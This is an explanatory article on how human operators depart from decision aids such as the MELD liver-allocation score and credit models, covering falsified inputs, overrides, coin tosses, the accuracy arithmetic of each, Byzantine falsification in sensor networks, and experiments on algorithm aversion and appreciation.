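# Human distrust of machine advice in high-stakes decisions: false inputs, overrides and coin tosses

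## Decision aids and three ways people depart from them

A decision aid is a formula or computer program that turns recorded facts about a case into a score, a ranking or a recommendation for a person to use. Banks use decision aids to grade borrowers, courts to estimate which defendants will reoffend, and hospitals to work out which patients need treatment first. The operator is the person who uses the aid, such as a loan officer, judge or doctor. The subject is the person the decision is about, such as a borrower, defendant or patient. Operators usually make the final decision, and in many settings they also enter the facts.

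People who use a decision aid do not always follow its advice. Some enter false data, some overrule the output, and occasionally someone facing a hard choice stops weighing reasons and tosses a coin. People may do any of these because they distrust the machine, or for quite different reasons.

### From blood tests to a donor liver

The allocation of donor livers in the United States includes all the relevant steps. A hospital's transplant team decides that a patient needs a new liver, adds the patient to a national pool, and enters laboratory results. A formula called MELD (model for end-stage liver disease) uses these results to compute a score. According to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, the score runs from 6 to 40, and a higher score means a greater risk of dying on the waiting list. OPTN ranks candidates by their risk of death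 within 90 days. MELD 3.0, the version introduced in 2023, combines creatinine (which rises as the kidneys fail), bilirubin (which rises as the liver fails), a measure of how slowly the blood clots, sodium, the blood protein albumin, and sex.

Patients are ranked anew for each donor organ, so none holds a fixed place in a queue. UNOS, the federal contractor that built the matching software, explains in *Is it really a list?* that the local organ procurement organization enters a donor's details and the software searches the whole pool of patients. The software screens for blood type, organ size and immune characteristics, takes account of urgency and waiting time, and produces a "match run", a ranked list for that one organ. The organization then offers the organ in that order, and each patient's team has one hour to accept or decline before the offer passes to the next patient.

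Input manipulation happens before the aid gives its output. The operator enters false data, or keeps changing the data until the aid gives the wanted result. Ticking one box can be enough. Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in Germany and several neighbouring countries, uses its own version of the score. Its *reMELD-Na calculator* includes a box for patients who have had dialysis at least twice in the past week. For an adult, ticking it sets creatinine to 2.5 milligrams per decilitre, the highest value that the formula counts. A patient whose blood test came back at 1.0 would then get the score of someone with failing kidneys. Doctors at some German hospitals did report dialysis that never took place. Input manipulation is much harder to find than open refusal, because everyone downstream follows the ranking exactly and the aid appears to have been obeyed.

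An override is a final decision that goes against the aid's output. For livers, this means passing over people on the match run, which puts patients in order. American regulators call this allocation out of sequence. *Staying Compliant*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, defines it as handling an organ in a way that departs from the match run and is inconsistent with OPTN policy. A surgeon who turns down a liver for one patient is usually not overriding the match run, because the rules leave it to the team to judge whether the organ suits that patient.

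A coin toss replaces the reasoning itself. Suppose the team is within its hour to decide, the liver comes from an elderly donor, and the patient might live long enough to get a better one. The MELD score is little help here because it compares patients with each other and contains no information about the next liver. If the reasons on each side still seem equally strong, the team faces what philosophers call indeterminacy, where the choice matters greatly but nothing settles it. A doctor could in principle use a randomizer, such as a coin, a lottery or a random-number program, as institutions sometimes do. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) argues that anyone who hands out a scarce good must either assess people or pool them, treating everyone in the pool alike through a queue or a draw, as the United States does with its diversity visas. A coin toss sets aside the human's judgment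 as well as the machine's, so a person who uses one may not distrust machines in particular.

### Operators who falsify and subjects who game

Most writing on false inputs concerns the people whom an algorithm scores. Bambauer and Zarsky define gaming as a deliberate change by these people that shifts the algorithm's estimate without changing what it estimates. Their example is a person whose health score depends on food purchases and a fitness tracker. Buying carrots without eating them and strapping the tracker to the dog would be gaming, but starting to exercise and eat well would not, because the person's health would improve along with the score.

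Their definition covers only what subjects do, but the concern here is operators who falsify data. The two groups need separate treatment even when the false entry is identical. A patient who lies to the doctor about drinking is gaming the score, while a doctor who knows the truth and records the lie anyway is manipulating the input. The patient's reason is usually clear, and it need not involve any view about how good the score is. The doctor's reason is less obvious, because the benefit often goes to somebody else and everyone relies on the doctor to get the record right.

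Some inputs call for judgment, which can make it hard to tell a generous entry from a false one. For example, OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation* lets the transplant program decide, in consultation with the patient, which sex to enter for the calculation. Entering a creatinine value involves no such judgment, because the laboratory either reported that value or did not.

### Measuring how far people follow advice

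A yes-or-no decision shows plainly whether the operator overrode the aid. When the output is a number, people can also go part of the way, and experimenters track this with the weight of advice. They ask for a first estimate, show the advice, ask for a final estimate, and compute

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a doctor first estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days at 20%. The aid's figure is 40%, and the doctor settles on 25%. The weight of advice is (25 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20), or 0.25. It would be 0 if the doctor had ignored the aid and 1 if the doctor had adopted its figure.

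Whether 0.25 is too low depends on how good the advice is. If the doctor and the aid are equally accurate, neither tends to err high or low, and their errors are unrelated, it is best to average the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants is called discounting, and people discount human advisers too. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that respondents tended to put more weight on their own opinion than on the adviser's. So a low weight on a machine's advice is not evidence of distrust in machines unless it is compared with the weight the same people give a human's advice.

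Algorithm aversion means choosing human judgment over an algorithm that is known or shown to be more accurate. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm. Experimenters have found both. Measuring the weight of advice requires an estimate the person made before seeing the output. Courts and banks rarely record one, so studies of systems in use mostly count overrides instead.

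### Formulas against experts

Departures from a decision aid matter because, as a long line of research suggests, experts usually do not predict better than the aid. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces this research to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts, such as the nature of the crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. They did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

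A 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin was stronger evidence against expert judgment, because the experts had much more information. Sarbin used an equation to predict the grades of first-year college students from two numbers, an aptitude score and the high school record. College counsellors had both numbers, plus an interviewer's notes, further test scores, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview of their own. They predicted grades about as well as the equation for women and worse for men.

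The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* gathered the roughly 20 available comparisons between clinical prediction, in which a person combines the facts in their head, and statistical prediction, in which a formula combines them. In every study the formula did as well or better (one apparent exception turned out to rest on a statistical error). The book upset many clinicians and led to decades of further tests. By 1996 Grove and Meehl had counted 136 studies on health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the experts were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about even in 64. A clear difference meant a gap about as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that the formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than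 the experts.

In most of the 136 studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never had more information than the experts. This advantage makes the experts' 8 wins and 64 ties less impressive. Grove and Meehl looked for a field or profession in which the 8 wins clustered and found none. Years of training and experience made little difference.

In one older study from their review, Phyllis Wittman's 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy identified 90% of those who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff identified 52%. The 30 items on the scale were largely psychiatric impressions, some quite vague. People supplied these impressions, and the scale only added them up. An aid of this kind can combine information better than experts do and still depend on them completely for honest entries.

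### The broken leg

In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout condense these findings into what they call the Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling: given the same evidence, formulas predict social outcomes at least as reliably as human experts, and typically more so. The condition matters because, as Meehl had already seen, a person may have decisive evidence that the formula doesn't include. If a formula gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer learns that the professor has just broken a leg, the sensible choice is to override the formula.

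The broken leg is private information, a relevant fact that the operator knows and the decision aid does not. It is unusual because anyone can check it, it is too rare for the formula's designers to have included it, and it outweighs everything they did include. A surgeon who learns that the patient at the top of the match run developed a severe infection this morning has the same kind of information. Sarbin's counsellors also had a great deal of private information about their students, but it gained them nothing, presumably because little of it was decisive and they had no good way to tell how much it should count. In practice, an ordinary hunch can feel just as decisive as a broken leg to the person who has it.

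An operator can also have good reason to doubt a decision aid without knowing anything special about the case. Before 2023 the MELD score understated the danger to many women. People with little muscle have low creatinine, and women tend to have less muscle than men, so their kidneys looked healthier than they were. OPTN corrected for this by adding 1.33 points for women. A doctor who said in 2015 that the score was unfair to a female patient was probably right, but entering a higher creatinine value would still have been falsifying data, and it would have moved the patient ahead of other women with the same disadvantage.

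### Four motives for the same act

When people speak of distrust, they usually mean that the operator's motive is doubt about the output's accuracy, either in this case or in general.

An operator may also accept the forecast but disagree with the goal. MELD ranks patients by who will die soonest without a transplant. A doctor might prefer to give the liver to whoever will live longest with it, or might put a longtime patient ahead of strangers. Such loyalty is also a disagreement about the goal, because the doctor's aim of saving this patient differs from the aim of the ranking. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that an algorithm's designers have to decide in advance which outcome it will predict (for a bank, say, late payment within a set period), whereas people differ over what counts as success, and one person may apply different standards on different days.

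People may depart from an aid out of self-interest even when they agree with it. A loan officer who earns a commission on each loan has a reason to improve a borrower's data even while believing that the original score was correct. Fear of blame can lead people either to reject the aid's advice or to follow it. A judge may detain a defendant whom the aid rates as low risk because a crime after release would be on the evening news. Another judge may follow the aid despite strong private doubts because the score would be a good excuse if the decision turned out badly.

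A false creatinine value looks the same in the record whatever the motive for entering it, so researchers have to infer the motive from what changes the behaviour. A perfectly accurate aid would remove only the first of the four motives. If loan officers stop altering data when their commission ends, they were probably not worried about the model. If judges override less once a committee shares the responsibility, fear of blame was part of the reason for their overrides. Asking people directly also helps, although a doctor who bent the rules has good reason to talk about the patient rather than the hospital's income.

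### Trusting the aid too much

Over-reliance is the opposite failure, in which the operator follows a decision aid that is wrong and could have known it was wrong. A team that acts on a sound score and still loses the patient is unlucky rather than over-reliant. During the switch to MELD 3.0, if a hospital had not entered one of the newly required laboratory values in time, OPTN blanked the patient's score and set the urgency to 6, the bottom of the scale, and the computer system displayed the reason. Anyone who read that 6 as a sign of good health despite the displayed explanation would have been over-relying.

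Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, describe calibration as the common theme of research on trust in such systems. On this view, reliance should match what the system can do, and people sometimes rely on it too much and sometimes too little. They count it as over-reliance when people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's, which seems too quick, since the algorithm's advice may be better. But the general point applies to every departure described above. A hospital that persuaded its doctors never to override the machine would prevent the justified overrides, the broken-leg cases, as well as the mistaken ones. The measure that matters is system accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct after both machine and operator have contributed, and it can fall when people trust the machine more.

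## How overrides, false inputs and coin tosses change accuracy

The effect of an override on system accuracy comes down to a short piece of arithmetic. Suppose a decision aid working alone is right in a share m of all cases, and the operator overrides it in a share q of them. In the cases the operator overrides, the aid would have been right with frequency a, and the operator is right with frequency h. Overriding removes the aid's correct answers in those cases, a share qa of the total, and puts the operator's correct answers, qh, in their place. Nothing else changes, so

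system accuracy = m + q(h − a).

The formula does not include the operator's overall skill. A doctor who is less accurate than the aid across a whole ward can still improve the results by overriding it for the right patients, and a more accurate doctor can make the results worse by choosing the wrong patients.

Many decisions have only two possible answers, such as granting or refusing a loan. An override then flips the aid's answer, so the operator is right exactly where the aid was wrong, and h = 1 − a. The formula becomes m + q(1 − 2a), and overriding helps only where the aid is right less than half the time. This condition is demanding if the aid is right in 70% of cases overall, because the operator has to find a group of cases in which it is wrong more often than right.

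### Good overrides, bad overrides and coins

If an aid is right in 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and an operator overrides it in 300, the effect on accuracy depends on how often the aid was right in those 300. If the overrides are unrelated to the aid's errors, the aid is right in 70% of those 300 cases. The operator then makes 210 correct answers wrong and corrects 90 wrong ones, so the number of correct answers falls from 700 to 580. If the operator is good at spotting the aid's mistakes, the aid might be right in only 40% of the 300. The operator then makes 120 correct answers wrong and corrects 180, so the total rises to 760.

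A coin gets about 150 of the 300 right, whichever cases they are.

| How the operator picks the 300 cases | Aid's accuracy on them | Follow the aid | Override | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without regard to the aid's errors | 70% | 70% | 58% | 64% |
| With a good eye for the aid's errors | 40% | 70% | 76% | 73% |

In both rows, the coin's accuracy is exactly halfway between that of following the aid and that of overriding it, because the coin agrees with the aid half the time and reverses its answer the other half. A coin toss is therefore more accurate than a bad override, but it is never the most accurate of the three choices, except in a tie. An operator who has lost faith in the aid but doesn't know where it fails would make fewer errors by tossing a coin than by overriding, and fewer still by following the aid. If the reasons in a case are balanced, a is about one half and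 tossing a coin does not reduce accuracy.

When there are more than two options, a random pick is right less often, and an override can replace one wrong option with another. For example, a random pick among four treatments is right only a quarter of the time.

### Knowing which disagreements to win

How often people follow an aid is a poor measure of how well they use it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an aid that is right 66.7% of the time and that people follow 66.7% of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override only its mistakes, but 33.3% if they override only its correct answers. If they follow the same aid 90% of the time, their accuracy can still be anywhere from 56.7% to 76.7%. For similar reasons, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends judging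 AI-assisted decision-making by objective performance and recovery from errors, and not only by how much trust or confidence people report.

An operator who overrides the aid at every disagreement is exactly as accurate as they would have been alone. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, say the main hope in keeping a person involved is that the person will complement the machine. To do so, the operator has to accept the machine's advice in some disagreements and override it in others. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) sets a benchmark for this, the accuracy achievable by combining the person's information and the machine's in the best possible way. Like the weight of advice, this benchmark requires the person's own first estimate.

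*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that settling disagreements by going with whichever party is surer can make decisions less accurate, even if both parties are calibrated. A party is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 80%, the event happens in 80%, and likewise for every other probability. For example, in an invented ward of 100 patients, the aid and the doctor each estimate the chance that a patient will deteriorate.

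| Patients | Aid's estimate | Doctor's estimate | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 80% | 60 |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | 10 |
| 15 | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 15 | 40% | 80% | 0 |

The aid and the doctor are both calibrated. The aid estimates an 80% chance of deterioration for 75 patients, of whom 60 deteriorate, and a 40% chance for 25 patients, of whom 10 do. The doctor's totals are the same. Either one alone, predicting deterioration whenever the estimate is above 50%, is right about 75 patients. Because 80% is further from 50% than 40% is, following whichever is surer means predicting deterioration in all 30 disagreements. All 30 predictions are wrong, and accuracy drops to 60%. Averaging the two estimates gives 60% in each disagreement and leads to the same 30 mistakes.

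The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the parties' probabilities into a yes or no. Unless the rule in effect always follows the same party, it will do worse in some setting than the less accurate of the two. The one exception is that a rule can safely follow a calibrated party that gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, whatever probability the other gives. A probability of 95% is not enough, because that party may be right far less often in the cases where the other disagrees. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving one side the decision and letting the other correct only obvious errors, which fits the broken-leg case well.

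A decision-maker can get around the theorem by knowing that the two parties' errors are independent or by having a record of how their combined predictions turned out. A hospital that had kept the records in the table would know that on this ward a disagreement meant the patient was fine and two estimates of 40% meant trouble, so it could get all 100 right. Individual operators seldom have such a record, so they usually have to guess the value of a, which determines whether their override helps.

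### Why a false input is harder to learn from

When a loan officer overrides the aid, the file records both the aid's recommendation and the officer's decision. If the aid recommended refusal and the officer approved the loan, the bank can check a year later how the loan turned out. If the officer instead inflates the borrower's income until the aid approves, the file shows an approval and no override. The bank cannot observe q, and it mistakes the joint accuracy of the aid and the officer for the accuracy of the aid alone.

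As before, flipping the aid's answer improves the decision only if the answer from honest inputs would have been wrong. But with false inputs, the displayed score no longer describes the borrower accurately. Suppose 900 borrowers honestly qualify for a grade with a 2% default rate, and 18 of them default. Officers use false inputs to get another 100 borrowers into the grade, and 5 of those default. The bank now has 23 defaults in 1,000 loans, a rate of 2.3%, but it still treats the grade's default rate as 2%.

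The increase is only 0.3 percentage points, which is the share of false cases (10%) multiplied by the gap in risk (3 points). A few very bad loans or many slightly worse ones could produce the same figure. The 100 borrowers in the false cases are two and a half times as risky as their grade implies, and nothing in the file identifies them. But the officers may know their customers and raise only sound borrowers above the cutoff, in which case the rate would stay at 2% or even fall. A bank that keeps every version of an application can check which of these happened.

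When an aid ranks people instead of approving them one by one, a false entry also affects everyone the falsified case overtakes. They are ranked too low even though their own scores are correct.

False inputs can also make later predictions less accurate, because developers refit their models on past records. Suppose that borrowers just below the line default at a rate of 5% and those above it at 2%. If officers falsify inputs to push 100 borrowers over the line, the recorded default rate above it rises to 2.3%. If they push 300, it rises to 2.75%, and a quarter of the original 3-point gap disappears. A model fitted to the falsified records will give the falsified input less weight, rate honest borrowers above the line as riskier than they are, and rate the pushed borrowers as safer than they are.

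The direction of the error depends on what doctors misreport. Doctors who report dialysis that never took place add patients with working kidneys to the group recorded as having kidney failure. A smaller share of that group then dies while waiting, so a formula refitted to the records would give kidney failure too little weight. This would most harm patients whose kidneys really are failing. Collecting more such records does not help, because errors in the same direction do not cancel out.

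The bank might respond by raising the line until the default rate returns to 2%. Honest borrowers near the line would then lose their loans. Officers would have more reason to think the score unfair, and they would have to cheat by more to get a borrower over the line.

### When reports stop carrying information

Engineers have studied how much false data a system can tolerate, mostly in sensor networks. They call a participant that may send false data Byzantine, after a classic problem about generals, some of whom are traitors. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019) reviews this work. It assumes that Byzantine participants can collude and bias the result arbitrarily, and notes that researchers had only recently begun to study their effect on machine learning.

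The basic result is simple enough to derive here. In the model that Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2014), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, analyse, many reporters observe the same situation, and each sends a yes or no to a centre that combines the reports. An honest reporter sends yes with probability d if the signal is present and with a lower probability e if it is absent. A share s of the reporters are falsifiers, and the centre does not know which ones. A falsifier turns a no into a yes with probability f, and a yes into a no with probability g. The centre can learn from the reports only if yes arrives more often when the signal is present than when it is absent. Subtracting one frequency from the other gives

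gap = (d − e) × [1 − s(f + g)].

The gap closes when s = 1/(f + g). If falsifiers flip every report, f and g are both 1, so the reports carry no information when half the reporters are falsifiers. For example, with d = 0.8 and e = 0.2, the honest half send yes 80% of the time when the signal is present and the falsifying half send it 20% of the time, so the average is 50%. When the signal is absent, the two figures swap and the average is still 50%. The centre would do just as well to ignore the reports and rely on its prior belief.

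If more than half of the reporters are falsifiers and they always flip their reports, the centre can still get information by reversing what it receives. A clever attacker therefore flips less often. If 80% of reporters are falsifiers, they remove all the information by choosing f and g that add up to 1.25.

Doctors and loan officers are rarely attackers of this kind, because they usually falsify in one direction only. A doctor who exaggerates one patient's illness has no reason to play down another's. In that case, f is 1 and g is 0, and the gap shrinks in proportion to the share of reporters who exaggerate. If 30% exaggerate, the gap shrinks by 30%, and it closes only if they all do.

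It also takes a larger share of falsifiers to make more detailed reports useless. In *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, Nadendla, Han and Varshney (2013) found that with M possible answers this critical share rises to (M − 1)/M, which is 75% for four answers and 99.6% for 256. However, they assume that falsifiers don't know how observations translate into answers and so can only spread their false reports evenly across the possible answers. That assumption doesn't hold for a doctor who knows which creatinine value earns the highest score.

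A falsifier's position in the network also matters. *Distributed Detection in Tree Topologies with Byzantines* (Kailkhura, Brahma and colleagues, 2013) studied layered networks, where reports travel upwards and a falsifier can alter everything that passes through it. The critical 50% then refers to the share of reports that falsifiers can reach. Suppose a network has 14 reporters, with two at the top, two below each of those, and two more below each of those. One falsifier at the top covers seven reports, its own and the six beneath it, which is enough to leave the centre with no useful information. A manager who enters the data for an entire department is in a similar position.

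The centre can overcome these limits if it can find out who is falsifying. In *Human-machine Hierarchical Networks for Decision Making under Byzantine Attacks*, Quan, Geng and colleagues (2023) simulated a network of 60 sensors and 20 people, in which some sensors falsify their reports and all the people are assumed to be honest. Each person starts from their own observation and keeps a running estimate of the odds that each sensor is honest. Suppose a person is 90% sure that a threat is present. With the values of d and e used above, they would expect an honest sensor to report "no" 26% of the time and a sensor that always flips its report to do so 74% of the time. If a sensor reports "no", the person therefore cuts the odds that it is honest to about a third of what they were. After ten rounds the people vote, having weighted each sensor's reports by its record.

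| Method | Error with 10% false sensors | With 50% | With 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of sensors and people | 0.00007 | 0.07 | 0.996 |
| Majority vote of people only | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| People who update their beliefs about sensors | 0.00000027 | 0.00000037 | 0.00000043 |

When 50% of the sensors are false, their reports cancel out and add only noise, and counting them equally raises the error from 0.0025 to 0.07. Belief updating works even when 90% are false, because a sensor that always flips its reports is as informative as one that never does, once people have identified it. Those figures assume that people know the share of false sensors. When they did not know it and assumed one half, the error stayed below 0.00004. *A Message Passing Approach for Decision Fusion in Adversarial Multi-Sensor Networks* (2017) describes a cruder method, which counts how often each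 reporter's messages disagree with the centre's overall decisions. This method can also succeed when most reporters send false messages.

With decision aids the roles are reversed, because people falsify the entries and the machine combines them. The algebra is the same, but both defences need repeated reports and a trustworthy source to compare them with. In a hospital, that source might be results sent straight from the laboratory. A doctor who reports honestly for most patients and falsifies only in close cases would also be much harder to identify than a sensor that flips every reading.

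### An operator who never finds out

Operators can misjudge an aid even if no one falsifies the records, because they see only some of the outcomes. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a doctor who decides, one patient after another, whether to perform a biopsy. The doctor has their own judgment and a machine's prediction, but does not know which is more accurate. They perform the biopsy if the probability of disease, given both and their current trust in the machine, passes a fixed threshold. They update that trust, using Bayes' rule, only after a biopsy, which shows whether the patient has the disease.

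For example, suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, and the doctor correctly diagnoses 80% of sick patients and 80% of healthy ones. The machine is right for 90% of each group, but the doctor knows only that the figure is either 90% or 70%. While trust is high, the doctor performs biopsies on exactly the patients the machine flags, 90 of them sick and 90 healthy. Each correct flag multiplies the odds that the machine is 90% accurate by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Each false alarm divides those odds by 3, because a 70% accurate machine would produce three times as many. After 90 of each, the doctor stops trusting the machine. The machine also correctly cleared 810 healthy patients, but nobody performed biopsies on them, so those correct results don't raise the doctor's trust.

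Once trust is low, the doctor relies on their own judgment and biopsies 80 sick and 180 healthy patients. The machine would have cleared many of them, so the doctor now sees cases where it is right about healthy patients. If the machine's errors are unrelated to the doctor's, it is right about 234 of the 260. Trust recovers, the doctor starts to follow the machine again, and false alarms accumulate again.

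De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if the machine is better and the disease is rare enough (affecting fewer than about a third of patients, with the numbers above), the doctor's belief swings back and forth forever. If the machine is worse and the disease is common (affecting more than about 65% of patients in this example), most of the flags that the doctor checks are correct because most patients are sick, and the doctor may become permanently convinced that the machine is better.

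Neither failure requires a dislike of machines. ESMT Berlin (2023), the authors' business school, said when announcing the work that systematic overriding need not come from algorithm aversion. The model can include such a dislike by having the doctor give the machine's errors more weight than they deserve. A strong enough bias replaces the doctor's endless hesitation with a settled, false belief that the better machine is worse. It also keeps the doctor from coming to trust a machine that really is worse.

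The doctor does learn the truth if they see every outcome. They can also learn it if they also draw the right conclusions from patients without a biopsy, by considering how often the machine's predictions match their own judgment. Seeing every outcome is rarely possible, because a hospital cannot perform a biopsy on everyone, a bank sees repayment only on loans it makes, and a court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if it releases them. Few busy people do the reasoning needed to learn from patients without a biopsy. The model shows that these failures can happen to a careful person, but measuring how common they are requires data.

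### When distrust is rational

Doubting an aid's output makes sense if the operator has good reason to think it is wrong more often than right in the cases at hand. That reason usually comes from private information, which has to be good. Quan and colleagues also examined people who combine a private signal with their ordinary judgment by a simple rule, acting if either one points to a threat or only if both do. In the simulation, a signal that gave false alarms 10% of the time was best ignored unless it caught more than 81% of real threats. Someone who weighed the signal more carefully could benefit from a weaker one, but a vague feeling about a defendant or a borrower is unlikely to come close to that standard.

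Private information can also be about the data. A loan officer who knows that colleagues inflate incomes is right to treat the 2% grade as 2.3% or worse. In this case, the colleagues' false inputs caused the officer's distrust.

A surgeon with a different goal, such as saving the most years of life, may also be justified in departing from a formula's ranking. Suppose the patient at the top of an urgency ranking has a 60% chance of dying within 90 days and would gain two years from a new liver, while the next patient has a 30% chance and would gain ten. Choosing the second patient is less accurate by the ranking's standard but more accurate by the surgeon's. Which standard should apply can't be calculated, because it depends on who has the authority to set the goal. In a national system, that is usually not the surgeon.

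A doctor can have good reason to override an aid that is probably right, because some errors do more harm than others. System accuracy counts every mistake the same, but missing an infection may be far worse than giving antibiotics to someone who did not need them. If a miss is nine times as bad, treatment is worthwhile whenever the probability of infection is above 10%. Suppose the aid recommends treatment only above 50%, and it gives 100 patients a probability of 20% each. Following it means 20 missed infections, and if each counts as 9 units of harm, the total is 180. Overriding it means 80 unnecessary treatments at 1 unit each, or 80 in total. Overriding is therefore the better decision, even though it is wrong for 80 of the 100 patients. If this happens regularly, though, the hospital should lower the aid's threshold, because not every doctor will make the correction.

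An operator with any of these reasons does better to override the aid openly, where the rules allow it, than to enter false data. Both lead to the same decision that day, but an override keeps the aid's answer to the true data on file beside the operator's. If the operator was right, that record could persuade the bank or the hospital to change the aid.

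## Experiments on whether people follow machine advice

Formulas usually predict at least as well as experts, yet people often choose the expert. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named this behaviour and proposed that it occurs partly because people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. A driver who takes a detour to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late will probably dismiss the mistake, but may stop using a navigation system that suggested the same detour.

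### Betting on a model after seeing it err

In the first of five studies, 361 people at a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They saw eight facts about each applicant, such as a test score, interview quality and the parents' education, and predicted how well the student later did, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model built on the same kinds of facts also made predictions.

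The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true answer after each. Another saw only the model's forecasts and the true answers, and a third made forecasts and saw the model's beside them. The control group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten forecasts in the final round, and earned $1 for each one within five percentiles of the truth.

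In the paid round, the model's forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average, while the participants' were off by 27. Betting on the model would have earned $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for betting on oneself. Even so, people who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to bet on it. The published test statistics imply a gap of about 40 percentage points between participants who had seen both sets of forecasts and those who had not seen the model's. Seeing their own errors did not make people significantly less willing to bet on themselves.

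People who saw only the model's forecasts might reasonably be put off by its mistakes, because they couldn't tell how hard the task was. But across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's forecasts and a human's, and for 610 of them the model was more accurate during practice. Even these 610 were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

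Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 410 people and then with 1,036, using a task in which the model had a bigger lead. Participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers and were off by about eight places on average, while the model was off by about four. People who had watched the model perform were still less likely to bet on it, but in the larger study the difference was only about 15 percentage points. Among participants in that study who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had seen it err.

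Pride in one's own judgment explains only part of the effect. In another study, 354 people chose between the model and the forecasts of a participant from the first study. Watching the model perform still made them less likely to bet on it, by a little over 20 percentage points. When 206 people did the admissions task, those who only had to come within 20 percentiles of the truth to earn a bonus were more confident in their own forecasts and bet on the model less than those with harder targets.

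Some loss of confidence in the model was justified, because people's initial expectations were far too high. In the larger airline study, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, but people got only about 2. Still, those who saw both sets of forecasts could compare the two. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human also bet on the human.

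Participants also rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Such improvement would be a good reason to be patient with a person who errs, but in the study of 206 people, who all practised with feedback, their average error fell only from 29.1 percentiles in the practice round to 28.6 in the paid round.

### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported a seemingly opposite result. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them advice of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Some participants read that it was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment. Others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true, and the advice was only one pound below the person's actual weight. The average weight of advice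 was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one.

The number was identical, so only the label can explain the difference. People also relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm in matters of taste. When 215 people forecast the chart positions of pop songs, they gave the advice a weight of 0.37 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.21 if they thought it came from people. When 286 people predicted how much a stranger would like a potential date, the weights were 0.38 for the algorithm and 0.26 for people. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to guess the dating result, with a $100 prize to encourage accuracy. On average, the researchers expected participants to prefer the human advice.

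People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it far too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told participants that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people. For the most accurate estimates, participants should have given the person's advice a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of about 1. They actually gave them weights of 0.24 and 0.34, so the shortfall was larger for the algorithm.

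### Why the two results differ

The two sets of experiments differ in several ways that affect the outcome.

| | Dietvorst and colleagues | Logg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's past record | Some groups saw 10 or 15 forecasts with the true answers | Participants saw none |
| Human alternative | Usually the participant | Usually other people |
| Response | One choice between human and model | Usually a revised estimate |
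| Main comparison | Having seen the model perform or not | Human label or algorithm label |

Whether people follow an algorithm's advice seems to depend most on whether they have seen it err. Nobody in Logg and colleagues' experiments saw the algorithm make a mistake. Neither did the control groups in the 2015 studies, and Logg and colleagues point out that those groups either preferred the model or were indifferent. The 2015 finding was about what happens after people see an algorithm err, though many later writers cite it as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general.

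Logg and colleagues reran the control condition of the airline task with 403 new participants to test whether it mattered whose forecast the algorithm was up against. In the group choosing between the algorithm and another participant's forecast, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% in the group choosing between the algorithm and their own forecast. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups, so the difference probably reflects people's high opinion of themselves.

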